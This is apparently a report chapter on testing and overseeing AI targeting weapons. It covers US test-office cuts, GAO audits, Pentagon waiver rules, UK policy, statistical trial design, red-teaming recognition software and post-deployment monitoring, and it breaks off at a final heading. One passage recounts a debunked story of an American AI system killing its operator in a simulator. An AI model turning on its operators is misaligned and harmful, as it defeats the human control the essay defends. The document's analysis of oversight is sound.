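In March 2026 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body with more than 3,000 members, criticised what it called a high-level push for "untested, immature AI" in defence. Its *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) urged Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical fields unless it has proper safeguards and has passed careful tests. The tests would have to cover the AI's accuracy in the setting where people will use it and whether it helps them "detect and respond to AI errors".

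Decades of research support the society's general concern. It cites a National Academies report which found that people who supervise automation often understand it poorly, struggle when they have to intervene and lose their manual skills. But the statement doesn't examine the trials of any particular weapon, so it is weak evidence of how good those trials are. The society's members would also benefit from more of this work. HFES's earlier *Human Systems Integration Policy Statement* recommended that only certified professionals oversee it.

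The statement says that AI is reaching the armed forces without enough testing, and it calls for tests that members of the issuing body know how to run. It does not claim that human factors methods fail. To that extent, it is compatible with Salmon and colleagues' view that existing processes can manage most risks of poor performance.

Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that existing testing frameworks "are not suitable for AI systems that work alongside humans", because they can't account for unpredictable human behaviour. His example was Britain's Watchkeeper drones, whose crashes he blamed on human error. He also called it irresponsible to make people take decisions alongside machines that act in fractions of a second.

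Ramchurn is right that testing the software alone would miss these problems. But testers can measure how often officers approve wrong targets without predicting what each officer will do. Baker and colleagues exposed a severe weakness using 17 volunteers and a virtual reality headset. A ministry could run a similar test with serving officers and its own screen design, long before the weapon was finished.

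The existing rules allow such a trial. A briefing published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, defines a system's total performance as what it achieves with its human users under the intended operating conditions. By that definition, a complete test of the launcher program must include officers working at the pace of a campaign. It is also still US Department of War policy that planning for human systems integration should begin early in a programme. By the time of the operational test, the ministry may already have paid for the software and fixed the number of reviewers, so a bad result would be much harder to act on.

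In a suitable trial, testers would plant known errors among the nominations without telling the officers which they were. The errors would include outdated records as well as misidentified vehicles, and the trial would run at both a calm and a wartime pace. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes a similar exercise for systems already in use, where managers secretly insert mistakes into the AI's output to see whether people notice. In a headquarters, the managers would need a reliable way to remove the false target before anyone could fire at it. Repeating the drill would show whether officers had become less careful as they grew used to the program.

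If the officers did badly, designers could make them study the evidence for a set time before the AI's answer appears. Holbrook and colleagues suggest such a pause, and it fits the results for delayed markers. Asking officers to record their own answer first may not be enough, because the participants who worked with the robot did that and still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. The army could also add reviewers or limit the number of nominations. But each of these measures takes time or staff, and a commander may have bought the program to save both. If the army keeps the fast pace and the officers still catch only a tenth of the errors, officials should rate the program's risk almost as if nobody were checking it.

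## Are the checks being applied to AI systems now?

A trial with planted errors needs testers to run it and someone outside the project who can insist on it. For the largest American weapons programmes, that person is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose independent office helped to stop the Sergeant York gun. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that were redundant or not required by law, and to cut most of its civilian posts.

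### The test office after the cuts

The main evidence about the effects is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), for which the auditors examined staffing records and interviewed officials between January and June. Press accounts of the cut differ, mostly because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) took two starting figures from GAO, one for authorised posts and one for posts that somebody held. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, written soon after the order, gave a third:

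| What the figure counts | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Civilian posts with someone in them | 106 | 30 | 72% |
| Civilian employees, according to CBS News | 118 | 30 | 75% |

By any of these counts, the office was to lose about three-quarters of its civilian staff. The defence commentary site War on the Rocks wrote that Hegseth had cut the staff roughly in half, which understates the civilian cut.

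Military Times (2026) reported that staffing had "partially recovered" to 45 positions by September 2025, but this may not have been a recovery. The office was still issuing layoff notices in October, so staffing could still have been falling when it reached 45. The figure could also be the 30 civilians and 15 uniformed staff in CBS's account added together, with no rehiring. GAO's staffing chart leaves out military staff, so if the figure came from there, it is more likely that staffing was still falling.

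The office also oversees fewer weapons. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in 2025. GAO gives 173 as the total after the office removed programmes from the list. Breaking Defense mistakenly reported it as the total in May 2025, before the office removed 90.

Some of the programmes missing from the list had finished their tests, others had ended or merged, and the office decided that the rest no longer needed oversight. The shorter list is harmless if most of the programmes were finished, but not if officials dropped them because nobody was left to oversee them. In August 2026, members of the Senate and House armed services committees sent Hegseth a letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), asking what part the staff cuts had played.

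Each person has more to do, even though the list of programmes is shorter. Before the order, the office had 265 programmes and 106 civilian staff, or 2.5 programmes per civilian. With 173 programmes and 30 civilians, there are 5.8. With 45 staff the figure would be 3.8, about 50% more than before. These are rough averages, because the staff totals include administrators and leave out the military. To return to 2.5 programmes per civilian with a staff of 30, the office would have to cut its list to 75.

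The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. GAO noted a particular lack of expertise in electronic warfare, the use of radio and radar signals to jam or deceive an enemy. An officer without that background may not notice that a drone's trial plan leaves out jamming. The reorganisation also closed a directorate that covered emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space gained staff faster than most of the office.

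The office lost standing as well. Its deputy directors had held a civilian rank roughly equal to a two-star general's, which helped them in arguments with the services, but lower-ranking action officers took over those roles in addition to their own work. Hegseth also ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research body that stored the office's test data, and officers had trouble accessing the data for about two months.

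GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it didn't identify any that had. Much of its evidence comes from the officers, who have an interest in showing that their work matters, but the workload figures don't depend on their opinion. It might also take years to discover a weapon's faults, as it did with the Mark 14 torpedo, so the lack of a known case after one year is only mildly reassuring.

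Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the checks are being applied. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had taken all of the office's unclassified annual reports off its website, according to the committee members' letter. The Pentagon defends the cuts by saying they will save money, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The director must still give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report.

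### Weapons outside the office's mandate

The director of the test office can't veto a weapon, and only the largest programmes have to wait for the director's report before entering full production. CBS News overstated the office's power when it wrote that no weapon can enter full production without the office's approval.

The office's oversight doesn't automatically cover prototypes and mature designs on the faster middle-tier pathway. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. A weapon such as the imagined launcher-hunting munition could easily be among the roughly 95 it wasn't overseeing.

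Some action officers worried that the services might choose this pathway to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this concern but didn't establish that any service had done so. A service may choose the pathway simply to get the weapon sooner, but the effect on outside scrutiny is the same. The covering letter to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee such programmes.

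The middle-tier pathway is growing. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon plans to invest at least $49 billion in 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programmes. Of 40 programmes that entered the pathway between 2018 and 2025, 18 had immature technologies when they entered. An AI munition could also enter with immature technology, such as recognition software that had worked only on pictures resembling its training data. That would be a reason for more outside testing, but the pathway guarantees less of it.

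### Test rules that start too late

Six months earlier, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) had examined the Pentagon's test policies themselves, comparing them with four practices common among companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies involve testers early, test in repeated short cycles, keep asking users what they think, and use digital twins, which are computer models of a product that testers can run alongside the real one.

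The policies for software and for urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but the policies for major weapons and middle-tier programmes, which account for most of the spending, largely did not. GAO also looked at the plans of eight weapons programmes and found no evidence that they had used the practices.

GAO mainly complains that testing comes too late to influence the design. For an AI munition, involving testers early might determine whether anyone counts the right errors. A tester who reads the draft requirement can point out that it omits false alarms. Once the contract is signed, the supplier can charge for adding them. Testing in short cycles also suits software that developers retrain every few months.

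GAO made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon and the services. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, and GAO stood by all 13. By 12 August 2026, neither the Pentagon nor the services had dealt with any of the recommendations, according to the committee members' letter. The letter comes from critics of Hegseth, and eight months is a short time in which to rewrite military policy.

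In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to modernise its test facilities, streamline test requirements and reduce test oversight. GAO had already sent the Pentagon its draft, so it didn't judge whether these changes would help. The first two could fit GAO's advice well, but it had not recommended reducing oversight.

### The responsible AI office

The Pentagon also has a Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and so speed up its adoption. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examined how well this was working.

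In February 2026 the division, which is only part of the Pentagon's AI office, had filled three of its ten authorised posts. KJZZ and Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) both took this figure from GAO, so they don't independently confirm it. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the AI office was being restructured.

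The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI that month. The division's three members don't have to inspect them all, because the services and agencies carry out the policy and the division supplies guidance and tools. But the guidance is also behind schedule. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. A council in which the services could share problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said they had difficulties in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

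The ten AI projects in GAO's survey included some that identify targets automatically. Six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in using the system in the field. That is a fairly good sign, since finding risks is the purpose of an assessment, and the teams that reported none may have looked less hard. Four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, which is more worrying because testers may never check whether a system follows a principle that isn't in its requirements.

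Ten projects are too few to represent 378, and the officials were describing their own work. The director of the GAO review told reporters that the principles aren't binding rules. A team could follow them all and still build an inaccurate recogniser. The survey is better evidence of how seriously projects take the Pentagon's guidance than of how accurate their systems are.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to deal with the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter, but it had done neither by 22 October.

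The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. Under Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, it means using models whose makers don't restrict lawful military uses, and "objectivity" becomes a main criterion for buying models. Neither the definition nor the criterion limits how often a model may be wrong.

### The waiver board and the 30-day rule

The same strategy created a Barrier Removal Board. According to War on the Rocks, the board can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring as long as they are "non-statutory", which means that they come from the Pentagon's own policy and not from an act of Congress. Sorting the main checks on an AI weapon by their source shows how far this power could reach:

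| Check | Source | Could the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test director approves the operational test plan of a major programme | Law | No |
| Test director reports before a major programme enters full production | Law | No |
| Live-fire tests of major weapons | Law | No |
| Independent set of test pictures that developers never see | Pentagon manual | In principle |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Pentagon directive | In principle, but the law requires notice to Congress if the Pentagon waives the review |
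| Responsible AI principles | Pentagon memorandum | Already non-binding |

The protected checks are older and apply to large weapons of any kind. Most of the checks written specifically for AI are Pentagon policy, so the board could waive them without asking Congress. That doesn't show that it has done so. A waiver can also be sensible, for instance if two offices require the same test. The board can't waive the law of war, so it would still be unlawful for troops to use an indiscriminate weapon, even if the board excused the project from some of the paperwork that would reveal the problem.

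Statutory checks can also fall short. A military service doesn't need a waiver if its weapon programme is too small for the law to apply, or is on an acquisition pathway the law doesn't cover. And an office with 30 civilians can give a test plan the approval the law requires without having had time to find what is missing from it.

The strategy also requires the Pentagon to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of their release. This rule applies to products such as the language model inside Maven, not to the recognition software in a munition. The Pentagon's AI test manual leaves out language models until better methods exist, so the kind of AI with the shortest deadline also has the weakest testing rules.

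Thirty days is long enough for some tests. A computer can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon and check the answers against a key. But a trial in which intelligence staff use the model at the pace of a military campaign takes longer to arrange and run. If a new model arrives every few months, testers might barely finish with one before the next replaces it.

Good results on one task are also weak evidence of good results on another. War on the Rocks cites the HalluLens benchmark, on which frontier models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, some made up an answer up to 94% of the time. These aren't military tasks, and newer models may do better, but the wide range is a reason to test each new model on the work officers will give it.

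The Pentagon has few people who could evaluate AI models quickly. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks supplied by the companies that sell the models, and that a new engineer may wait most of a year for a security clearance. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from allowing one company's frontier models on its most secret networks to allowing models from eight companies, without a matching increase in staff to evaluate them. The White House memorandum of June 2026 called for standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts. Both would help, but the memorandum didn't fund them.

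### The case for moving faster

In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that weapons may arrive less thoroughly proven, but that soldiers are in more danger without them. In January he said of military AI that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

Slow delivery is a serious problem. GAO found that major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years in 2019. Recognition software designed for the war expected 12 years ago would be nearly useless today. Hegseth's supporters are not the only people who complain about this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticised the "lagging pace" at which the military buys new technology and its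 slow use of lessons from recent wars.

Testing probably isn't the main cause of the delay, though programmes often blame it. GAO says tests reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans. If a test shows that a seeker doesn't work, repairing it may add a year to the schedule, but without the test the army would just get a faulty seeker a year earlier. The middle-tier pathway has lighter testing requirements, yet some of its programmes have still ended without producing anything that troops could use.

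Other delays have little to do with accuracy, and the waiver board could help by reducing them. The process for certifying that a program is secure enough for a government network was meant for software that rarely changes, and it can take 12 to 18 months. War on the Rocks criticises the strategy but calls the removal of such barriers long overdue.

Hegseth also argued that the test office duplicated other organisations' work. The Army, Navy and Air Force do have their own test organisations, which plan and carry out the trials while the independent office oversees them. Cutting the office doesn't cancel any of those trials. A service's testers may also know the weapon better than an overseer who follows six programmes.

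But an overseer's review adds to a service's own testing, because the overseer may reach a different conclusion. The army's test agency passed the Sergeant York, and the independent office didn't. Service testers can also depend on the people whose weapon they are judging. Air Force and Navy officials told GAO that they rely on weapons programmes to pay for new test tools, which some programmes can't afford.

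The cut is supposed to save more than $300 million a year from an office that cost about $377 million. That saving is small compared with the $2.4 trillion the Pentagon expects to spend on its costliest weapons. The $1.8 billion spent on the Sergeant York equals about six years of savings, even before adjusting for inflation. If the larger office would have prevented one such failure every six years, the cut will lose money. Nobody can show that it would have, but the committee members say the Pentagon hasn't produced an analysis to support the cut either.

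The best argument for speed is that armies can learn from use. An enemy may change its camouflage several times a year, so software that passes a long trial could be built for disguises the enemy no longer uses. A Ukrainian drone company can send a new version to the front, hear from the operators what went wrong and retrain the software. GAO recommends a similar approach, with short cycles of testing and constant advice from users.

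It works best for errors that the user can see. An operator knows when the software has failed to lock on to a tank under a net, but may not notice a launcher that the software never marked. An officer who believes a strike succeeded may also not notice that the software wrongly marked a lorry. Submarine captains similarly mistook the Mark 14 torpedo's early explosions for hits. Field trials need people who record what happened, look for misses and compare the results with other evidence.

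The Pentagon planned to demonstrate its faster approach by July 2026, with the first results from its priority AI projects. It missed the deadline and, according to War on the Rocks, has not commented on the projects' status. For now, the strongest examples of rapid learning come from Ukraine, where soldiers urgently need the weapons and see daily how they perform.

### Britain

The American audits do not cover British compliance. Projects may still be working towards some requirements of JSP 936, Britain's AI directive. To judge whether they comply, an auditor would need project records showing which AI systems have performance targets and matching trial results, which have received an exemption, and who accepted the remaining risk. The number of systems that officials sent back or withdrew would be especially useful, though a count of zero could mean either that the directive is working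 perfectly or that nobody is applying it.

### What Congress can do

Congress has already tried to protect the test office. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 obliges the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the duties set by law, and the committee members argue that Hegseth isn't complying. Congress also wanted a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. In May 2026 the office still hadn't delivered it, although it told GAO it was analysing its staff and workload.

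The next authorisation bill, for fiscal 2027, would be an obvious way to bring middle-tier weapons under the office's mandate or to write some of the AI test rules into law so that the waiver board couldn't waive them. In November the House and Senate were still negotiating the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain because Republicans wanted to pass their priorities before Democrats took control of both chambers. The Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, but hearings in 2027 would come too late to recover test data that wasn't collected the year before.

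## What evidence would show that a targeting system is accurate enough?

A law can require the Pentagon to test a weapon, but someone still has to decide what result counts as a pass. Testers need a claim specific enough for a trial to prove it wrong. "The munition recognises launchers accurately" is too vague, because a supplier could call almost any score accurate.

### A claim that could turn out false

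For the imagined munition that targets rocket launchers, the claim might be that, in daylight and in open country without snow, it will miss no more than 20% of launchers of three named types and attack no more than 1% of the other vehicles it passes. The claim would also be that it will do at least as well on both counts as trained operators who see the same video for the same length of time.

The claim needs two limits because a supplier could meet either one alone by moving the software's detection threshold. It also states the conditions it covers, so that a commander knows where the evidence applies and nobody can cite a summer trial to justify using the munition in a snowy wood.

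The comparison with operators follows a recommendation by the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, which wanted autonomous weapons benchmarked against the "operation and fallibility" of human-operated ones. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) said that research would look at where AI outperforms people, but that the priority was to get the best from people and AI together. It also named workload and training needs as likely benchmarks. Those are worth measuring, as long as nobody combines them with targeting errors in a single score, where a lighter workload could offset a strike on the wrong target.

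A targeting system can have a lower error rate than human operators and still not be accurate enough. The operators may be poor at the task, and a lower error rate can mean more errors if the number of strikes rises. If staff working by hand launch 1,000 strikes and 4% hit the wrong target, they make 40 wrong strikes. A system that halves the error rate but triples the number of strikes makes 60.

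### Why one figure can't serve every weapon

The right limits depend on the harm that each kind of error does. Let *q* be the probability that an object is a real target, *M* the harm if the weapon leaves a real target alone, and *W* the harm if it attacks something else. Attacking does less expected harm than holding fire only if *qM* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, which means

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

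If a missile that gets past a ship's gun would kill 100 sailors and a mistaken shot would kill 30 people in an aircraft, the gun should fire when *q* is above 30/130, or 23%. If a launcher that survives in a town would kill five people on average and a mistaken strike on a bus would kill 20, a munition overhead should attack only when *q* is above 20/25, or 80%. These numbers are invented, and under the law of war commanders can't decide by arithmetic, since they must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. But the calculation shows why a detection threshold that suits the ship would be reckless over the town. The Ministry of Defence similarly said that fighting at sea might warrant more autonomy than a complex urban environment.

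In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) ask whether a commander should tolerate a 5% error rate, and suggest that the answer depends partly on whether the AI controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. The earlier reviewer calculation showed that this distinction matters little if officers are too rushed to reject wrong recommendations.

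How accurate a system needs to be also depends on the alternative. In a House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2024), Earl Attlee argued that a country fighting for its survival would have to let its drones choose targets if jamming cut their links to operators. The fair comparison would then be with a drone that can't attack at all. This is a good reason to accept more missed launchers, because a munition that finds half of them is better than one that finds none. It is a much weaker reason to accept more attacks on the wrong targets, since jamming doesn't reduce the number of civilians nearby.

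### Who should set the limits?

The office that manages a US Air Force weapons programme writes its test plan, including the thresholds and evaluation criteria, according to the US National Academies. The service must approve the plan. If the programme is under outside oversight, the Pentagon's research office or the independent test director must also approve it, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*.

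A programme office knows what its technology can do, but its success depends on delivering the weapon, so it has a reason to choose a pass mark that the weapon will reach. Dividing the decision among several groups would be safer. Commanders can judge how many missed launchers they could accept, and lawyers and specialists in civilian harm can advise on the limit for wrong targets. An official outside the programme should approve both limits before seeing any results, to avoid a dispute like the one over the Sergeant York's trials.

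The Lords committee wanted an independent group of experienced executives to recommend how the Ministry of Defence should set clear criteria in advance and enforce them after a system enters service. The ministry said only that it would examine options for outside expertise, "potentially including an independent body".

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a weapon fails in a proportion *p* of trials and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through one trial without failing is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it gets through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want 95% confidence choose *n* so that a weapon as bad as *p* would have no more than a 5% chance of a perfect record:

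(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, this is roughly 3/*p*. If the testers allow one failure, they must add the chance of exactly one, *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), and need more trials to keep the total below 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
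| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers need separate trials for missed targets and wrong targets. Flying the munition past 299 launchers shows how often it misses them, but not how often it mistakes other objects for launchers. Measuring that requires at least 299 passes over lorries, buses, tractors and decoys.

Even a 1% limit on false alarms may be too high where targets are rare. In the earlier search area with 10 targets among 1,000 objects, software that detects 90% of targets needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1% or lower for 90% of its nominations to be correct. To show this, testers would need 2,995 passes over harmless objects without a false alarm.

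A test that allows no failures can also reject a good weapon. A weapon that fails in 0.5% of trials, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If the test allows one failure in 473 trials, the weapon's chance of passing rises to 32%. Larger tests that allow more failures are fairer to the supplier, without making a bad weapon more likely to pass.

Before they start, testers must choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan to pass a weapon if it has no failures in 299 trials, but after one failure they extend the test to 473 trials and pass the weapon if it has no more. A weapon that fails exactly 1% of the time then has a 7.6% chance of passing overall, although the testers would claim 95% confidence, which should limit that chance to 5%.

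### A thousand pictures that count as 93

Recognition tests usually violate the assumption that errors are independent. An aircraft that circles a launcher takes dozens of pictures of the same vehicle in the same light, so if the software gets one wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if an error on one picture makes errors on the others from that flight no more or less likely, and 1 if the software gets all of them right or all of them wrong.

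If each result has a variance of *v* (a measure of how much it varies by chance), the total of *m* independent results has a variance of *mv*. Correlation adds *ρv* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ways of pairing one result with another, which brings the variance to *mv*[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]. With *n* pictures in all and *m* from each flight, the average is therefore only as reliable as one from

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

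independent pictures. Take 1,000 pictures from 20 flights, which is 50 per flight, with a correlation of 0.2. They are worth 1,000/10.8, or about 93. If the software made no errors on 1,000 independent pictures, testers could rule out an error rate of 0.3% or more. With 93, they can rule out only about 3.2% or more.

Taking more pictures on each flight barely helps. At this correlation, 20 flights can never provide more information than 100 independent pictures, however many the camera takes. Spreading the same 1,000 pictures over 100 flights makes them equivalent to 357 independent pictures. A supplier who reports only "a million test images" has left out the numbers of flights, vehicles and locations, which matter more.

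The formula is approximate when errors are very rare. Testers can't estimate *ρ* from a trial without errors, because there is no pattern of errors to examine. They might estimate it from an earlier version of the software that made more mistakes, or more cautiously count each flight as one trial.

### Results for each condition

An overall score can hide a weakness in woods, as in the earlier comparison of an old method with new software, so each condition needs enough trials of its own. But running 299 trials for each of the 172,800 combinations counted earlier would take about 52 million trials. Testers also can't test a few combinations and infer the rest. The Department of Defense points out that machine learning lacks the theory this would require, and that small changes in the input often change the output chaotically.

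Testers can draw trial conditions at random from the full range in which the army wants to use a munition. The results give a valid upper limit on the average error rate, but only if the mix of conditions in the war resembles the mix in the trial. A project that can't run enough trials in woods and snow should not claim that the munition is accurate there.

Random sampling also doesn't cover an opponent who looks for weaknesses. For that, the army needs a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. The team should know roughly how the software works, see the results of each trial and change its camouflage or decoys before the next. The 95% rule doesn't apply to these trials because they aren't random. It is more useful to measure how much time and equipment the team needs to defeat the system. The munition isn't ready if two soldiers with a tarpaulin can learn to hide a launcher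 from it in an afternoon, even if it scored well in the random trials.

Some trials should include real targets that the weapon ought to leave alone. Earl Attlee described an example in the Lords debate, in which a drone finds an enemy armoured unit parked in a tight square in the open, without camouflage, while its crews sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. An officer who had read that enemy morale was collapsing would realise that the unit had given up. Recognition software might label every vehicle correctly and still recommend an unlawful attack.

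### When a simulation counts as evidence

Testers can run thousands of cheap trials in a simulator, including ones that would be dangerous in real life. But the simulated error rate is evidence about the real munition only if the software fails in the same situations in the simulator as in the real world.

Testers can check a simulator by flying the munition's seeker over 100 real scenes, rebuilding those scenes in the simulator and comparing the results scene by scene. Comparing only the totals isn't enough, because they can match by coincidence. Suppose the software fails on 10 of the real scenes and 10 of the simulated ones, but only one scene is on both lists. Chance alone would produce that much overlap, so the simulator hasn't reproduced what makes the software fail and shouldn't be trusted to predict how it will perform in fog.

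The check also covers only the conditions in which testers compared the simulator with reality. A simulator that matches reality in summer may render snow badly. Browne and Bailey would give mainly simulated training data only a moderate rating, and would require a check against real data as soon as possible. Simulation is better for finding faults than for proving that there are none, because testers can confirm a suspected fault with a few real flights.

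### Testing the people and the software together

If a person has to approve each target, the relevant measure is the combined accuracy of the person and the software. The Ministry of Defence accepts this and says it will assess "whole human-AI teams" along with their training and procedures. The planted errors and wartime pace described earlier make such a trial realistic. The trial also needs a comparison group that works without the software.

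In a hypothetical trial, two groups of officers judge the same 400 scenes, one group with the software and one without. On 358 scenes, both groups are right or both are wrong, so those scenes don't show which group is better. On the remaining 42, the group with the software is right 30 times and the other group 12 times. If the software made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the software probably helps.

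Testers should still look closely at the 12 scenes where officers did better without the software. If most of them show ambulances, the software is introducing a serious new kind of error, even though officers do better overall with it.

### Who runs the test, and on what data

The secret test pictures that the US Department of Defense requires lose their value if developers can keep submitting new versions. A weapon with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If a supplier submits ten versions with this failure rate, and their errors are unrelated, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers naturally put forward whichever version did best.

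Versions of the same software usually make similar errors, so the real chance would be lower. Testers should still limit the number of attempts, report every one, and use new pictures for the final test. They should also withhold the detailed results, because a developer who learns which pictures the software got wrong can correct those errors without making it more accurate on other pictures.

### Is it impossible to test everything?

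The Lords committee wrote that testing autonomous weapons properly against all possible scenarios is "extremely challenging and indeed may be impossible". It therefore asked the government to develop testing standards covering data quality, how people and machines interact, transparency and resilience, so that only sufficiently reliable and predictable systems would enter service.

In the *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (Hansard, 2024), the Earl of Erroll said that the phrase "against all possible scenarios" had amused him because it reminded him of a German general's remark that an opponent with only two possible courses of action will always adopt the third.

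He was right that nobody can list every scenario, but the committee hadn't asked for that, no earlier weapon had met such a standard, and the statistical rules don't require it. Pollsters can estimate how a country will vote without asking everyone, and 299 randomly chosen trials can put an upper limit on the error rate across millions of untested scenes. The general's remark is a much better objection to the rules' assumption that the trials and the war draw on the same range of scenes. An enemy who adopts the third course is outside that range. More trials from the old range won't help, so the army needs a red team before release and a way to notice new tactics afterwards.

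In its written reply, the Ministry of Defence agreed that AI weapons must be rigorously tested but said that its existing processes were already "robust and effective". It promised to review its test policies and update them where necessary. It also said that developers might have to retrain and retest a model if its surroundings or use changed. The minister, the Earl of Minto, repeated in the debate that the ministry "already has effective processes and procedures in place" (Hansard).

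This is close to the verdict of Salmon and colleagues, and the ministry offered no more evidence than they did. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, complained that the government gave "no detail" on how it would create the standards. Later that year the Ministry of Defence supplied some in *JSP 936*, which requires performance targets for stated conditions. But each project still chooses its own targets, so the committee still has no common standard for how much evidence is enough.

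### What the war can add

Baroness Hodgson, a member of the committee, said that however much testing people do, it is hard to know whether a system is accurate until the armed forces deploy it, according to Hansard. Deployment provides the right enemy, weather and operators, but it often doesn't show whether the weapon hit the right target. Hodgson's own example illustrates this problem. The British Post Office used faulty accounting software for years and prosecuted branch managers over losses that the software had wrongly recorded.

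After a strike, analysts usually compare pictures from before and after to judge whether the weapon hit its aim point, how much damage it did, and whether the target can still function. They may also have the weapon's own video, intercepted messages or reports from people on the ground. A crater in the right place shows that the weapon hit its aim point, but it may not show who was in the building. A burnt lorry and a burnt launcher can look alike from above, and analysts may be unable to check on the ground because the enemy holds the area or has removed the wreckage. They may also rely on the target list to identify what was hit, so a wrong entry can make a wrong strike look like a success.

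Strikes that investigators can't check can leave the overall error rate very uncertain. If investigators establish the truth about 300 of 1,000 strikes and find that six were wrong, the error rate among those 300 is 2%. The overall rate would be 0.6% if the other 700 were all correct, and 70.6% if they were all wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the unchecked strikes may well have a higher error rate than the rest, for example because they took place in towns the enemy controls.

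An army can narrow the range by thoroughly investigating a random sample of strikes instead of waiting for complaints. It also needs to look for targets the software missed, which investigating strikes won't reveal. Analysts could search a random sample of the video in which the software found nothing. A sample of any nominations that officers rejected is also worth checking, because some may have been real launchers.

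Armies could also learn more from one another. Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister, told the Lords that airlines make flying safer for everyone by sharing information about what goes wrong. His military example was a report that an American AI system had killed its operator in a simulator, apparently the thought experiment that Willison traced. American officials told the committee that it had never happened. Although his example was poor, sharing information about failures is a sound idea, at least among allies that use similar software.

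### When to retest and when to withdraw

*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025), a briefing for the Pentagon's developmental test office, recommends that the department stop treating testing as a single event. In practice, someone has to decide beforehand what would require a weapon's accuracy to be reassessed.

The army should repeat the affected tests whenever new software, a new camera, a move from desert to forest or a new kind of enemy decoy takes the munition outside the conditions of its trial, even if no errors are known. In the meantime, it should use the munition only in conditions where the trial results still apply. A material change to the weapon should also prompt a new legal review, and the Ministry of Defence says it would. The Lords committee had asked the ministry to set thresholds for such reviews, particularly for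 weapons that keep learning in use, but the ministry's reply gave none.

Other triggers depend on results. If the limit is 1% and investigators check a random sample of 200 strikes, a munition that only just meets the limit would average about two wrong strikes. It would produce six or more less than 2% of the time, so finding that many is a good reason to withdraw the munition until someone finds the cause.

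Waiting for six wrong strikes is hard to justify if an earlier sign is available. One such sign is a sudden rise in the share of nominations that officers reject. Another is a single error that the trials suggested should almost never happen, such as an attack on a marked ambulance. The army can suspend the munition after one such error and restore it quickly if the cause was not the software. Because an army under attack will be reluctant to lose the use of some launchers, it is better to write the suspension rule in peacetime.

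### A readiness framework

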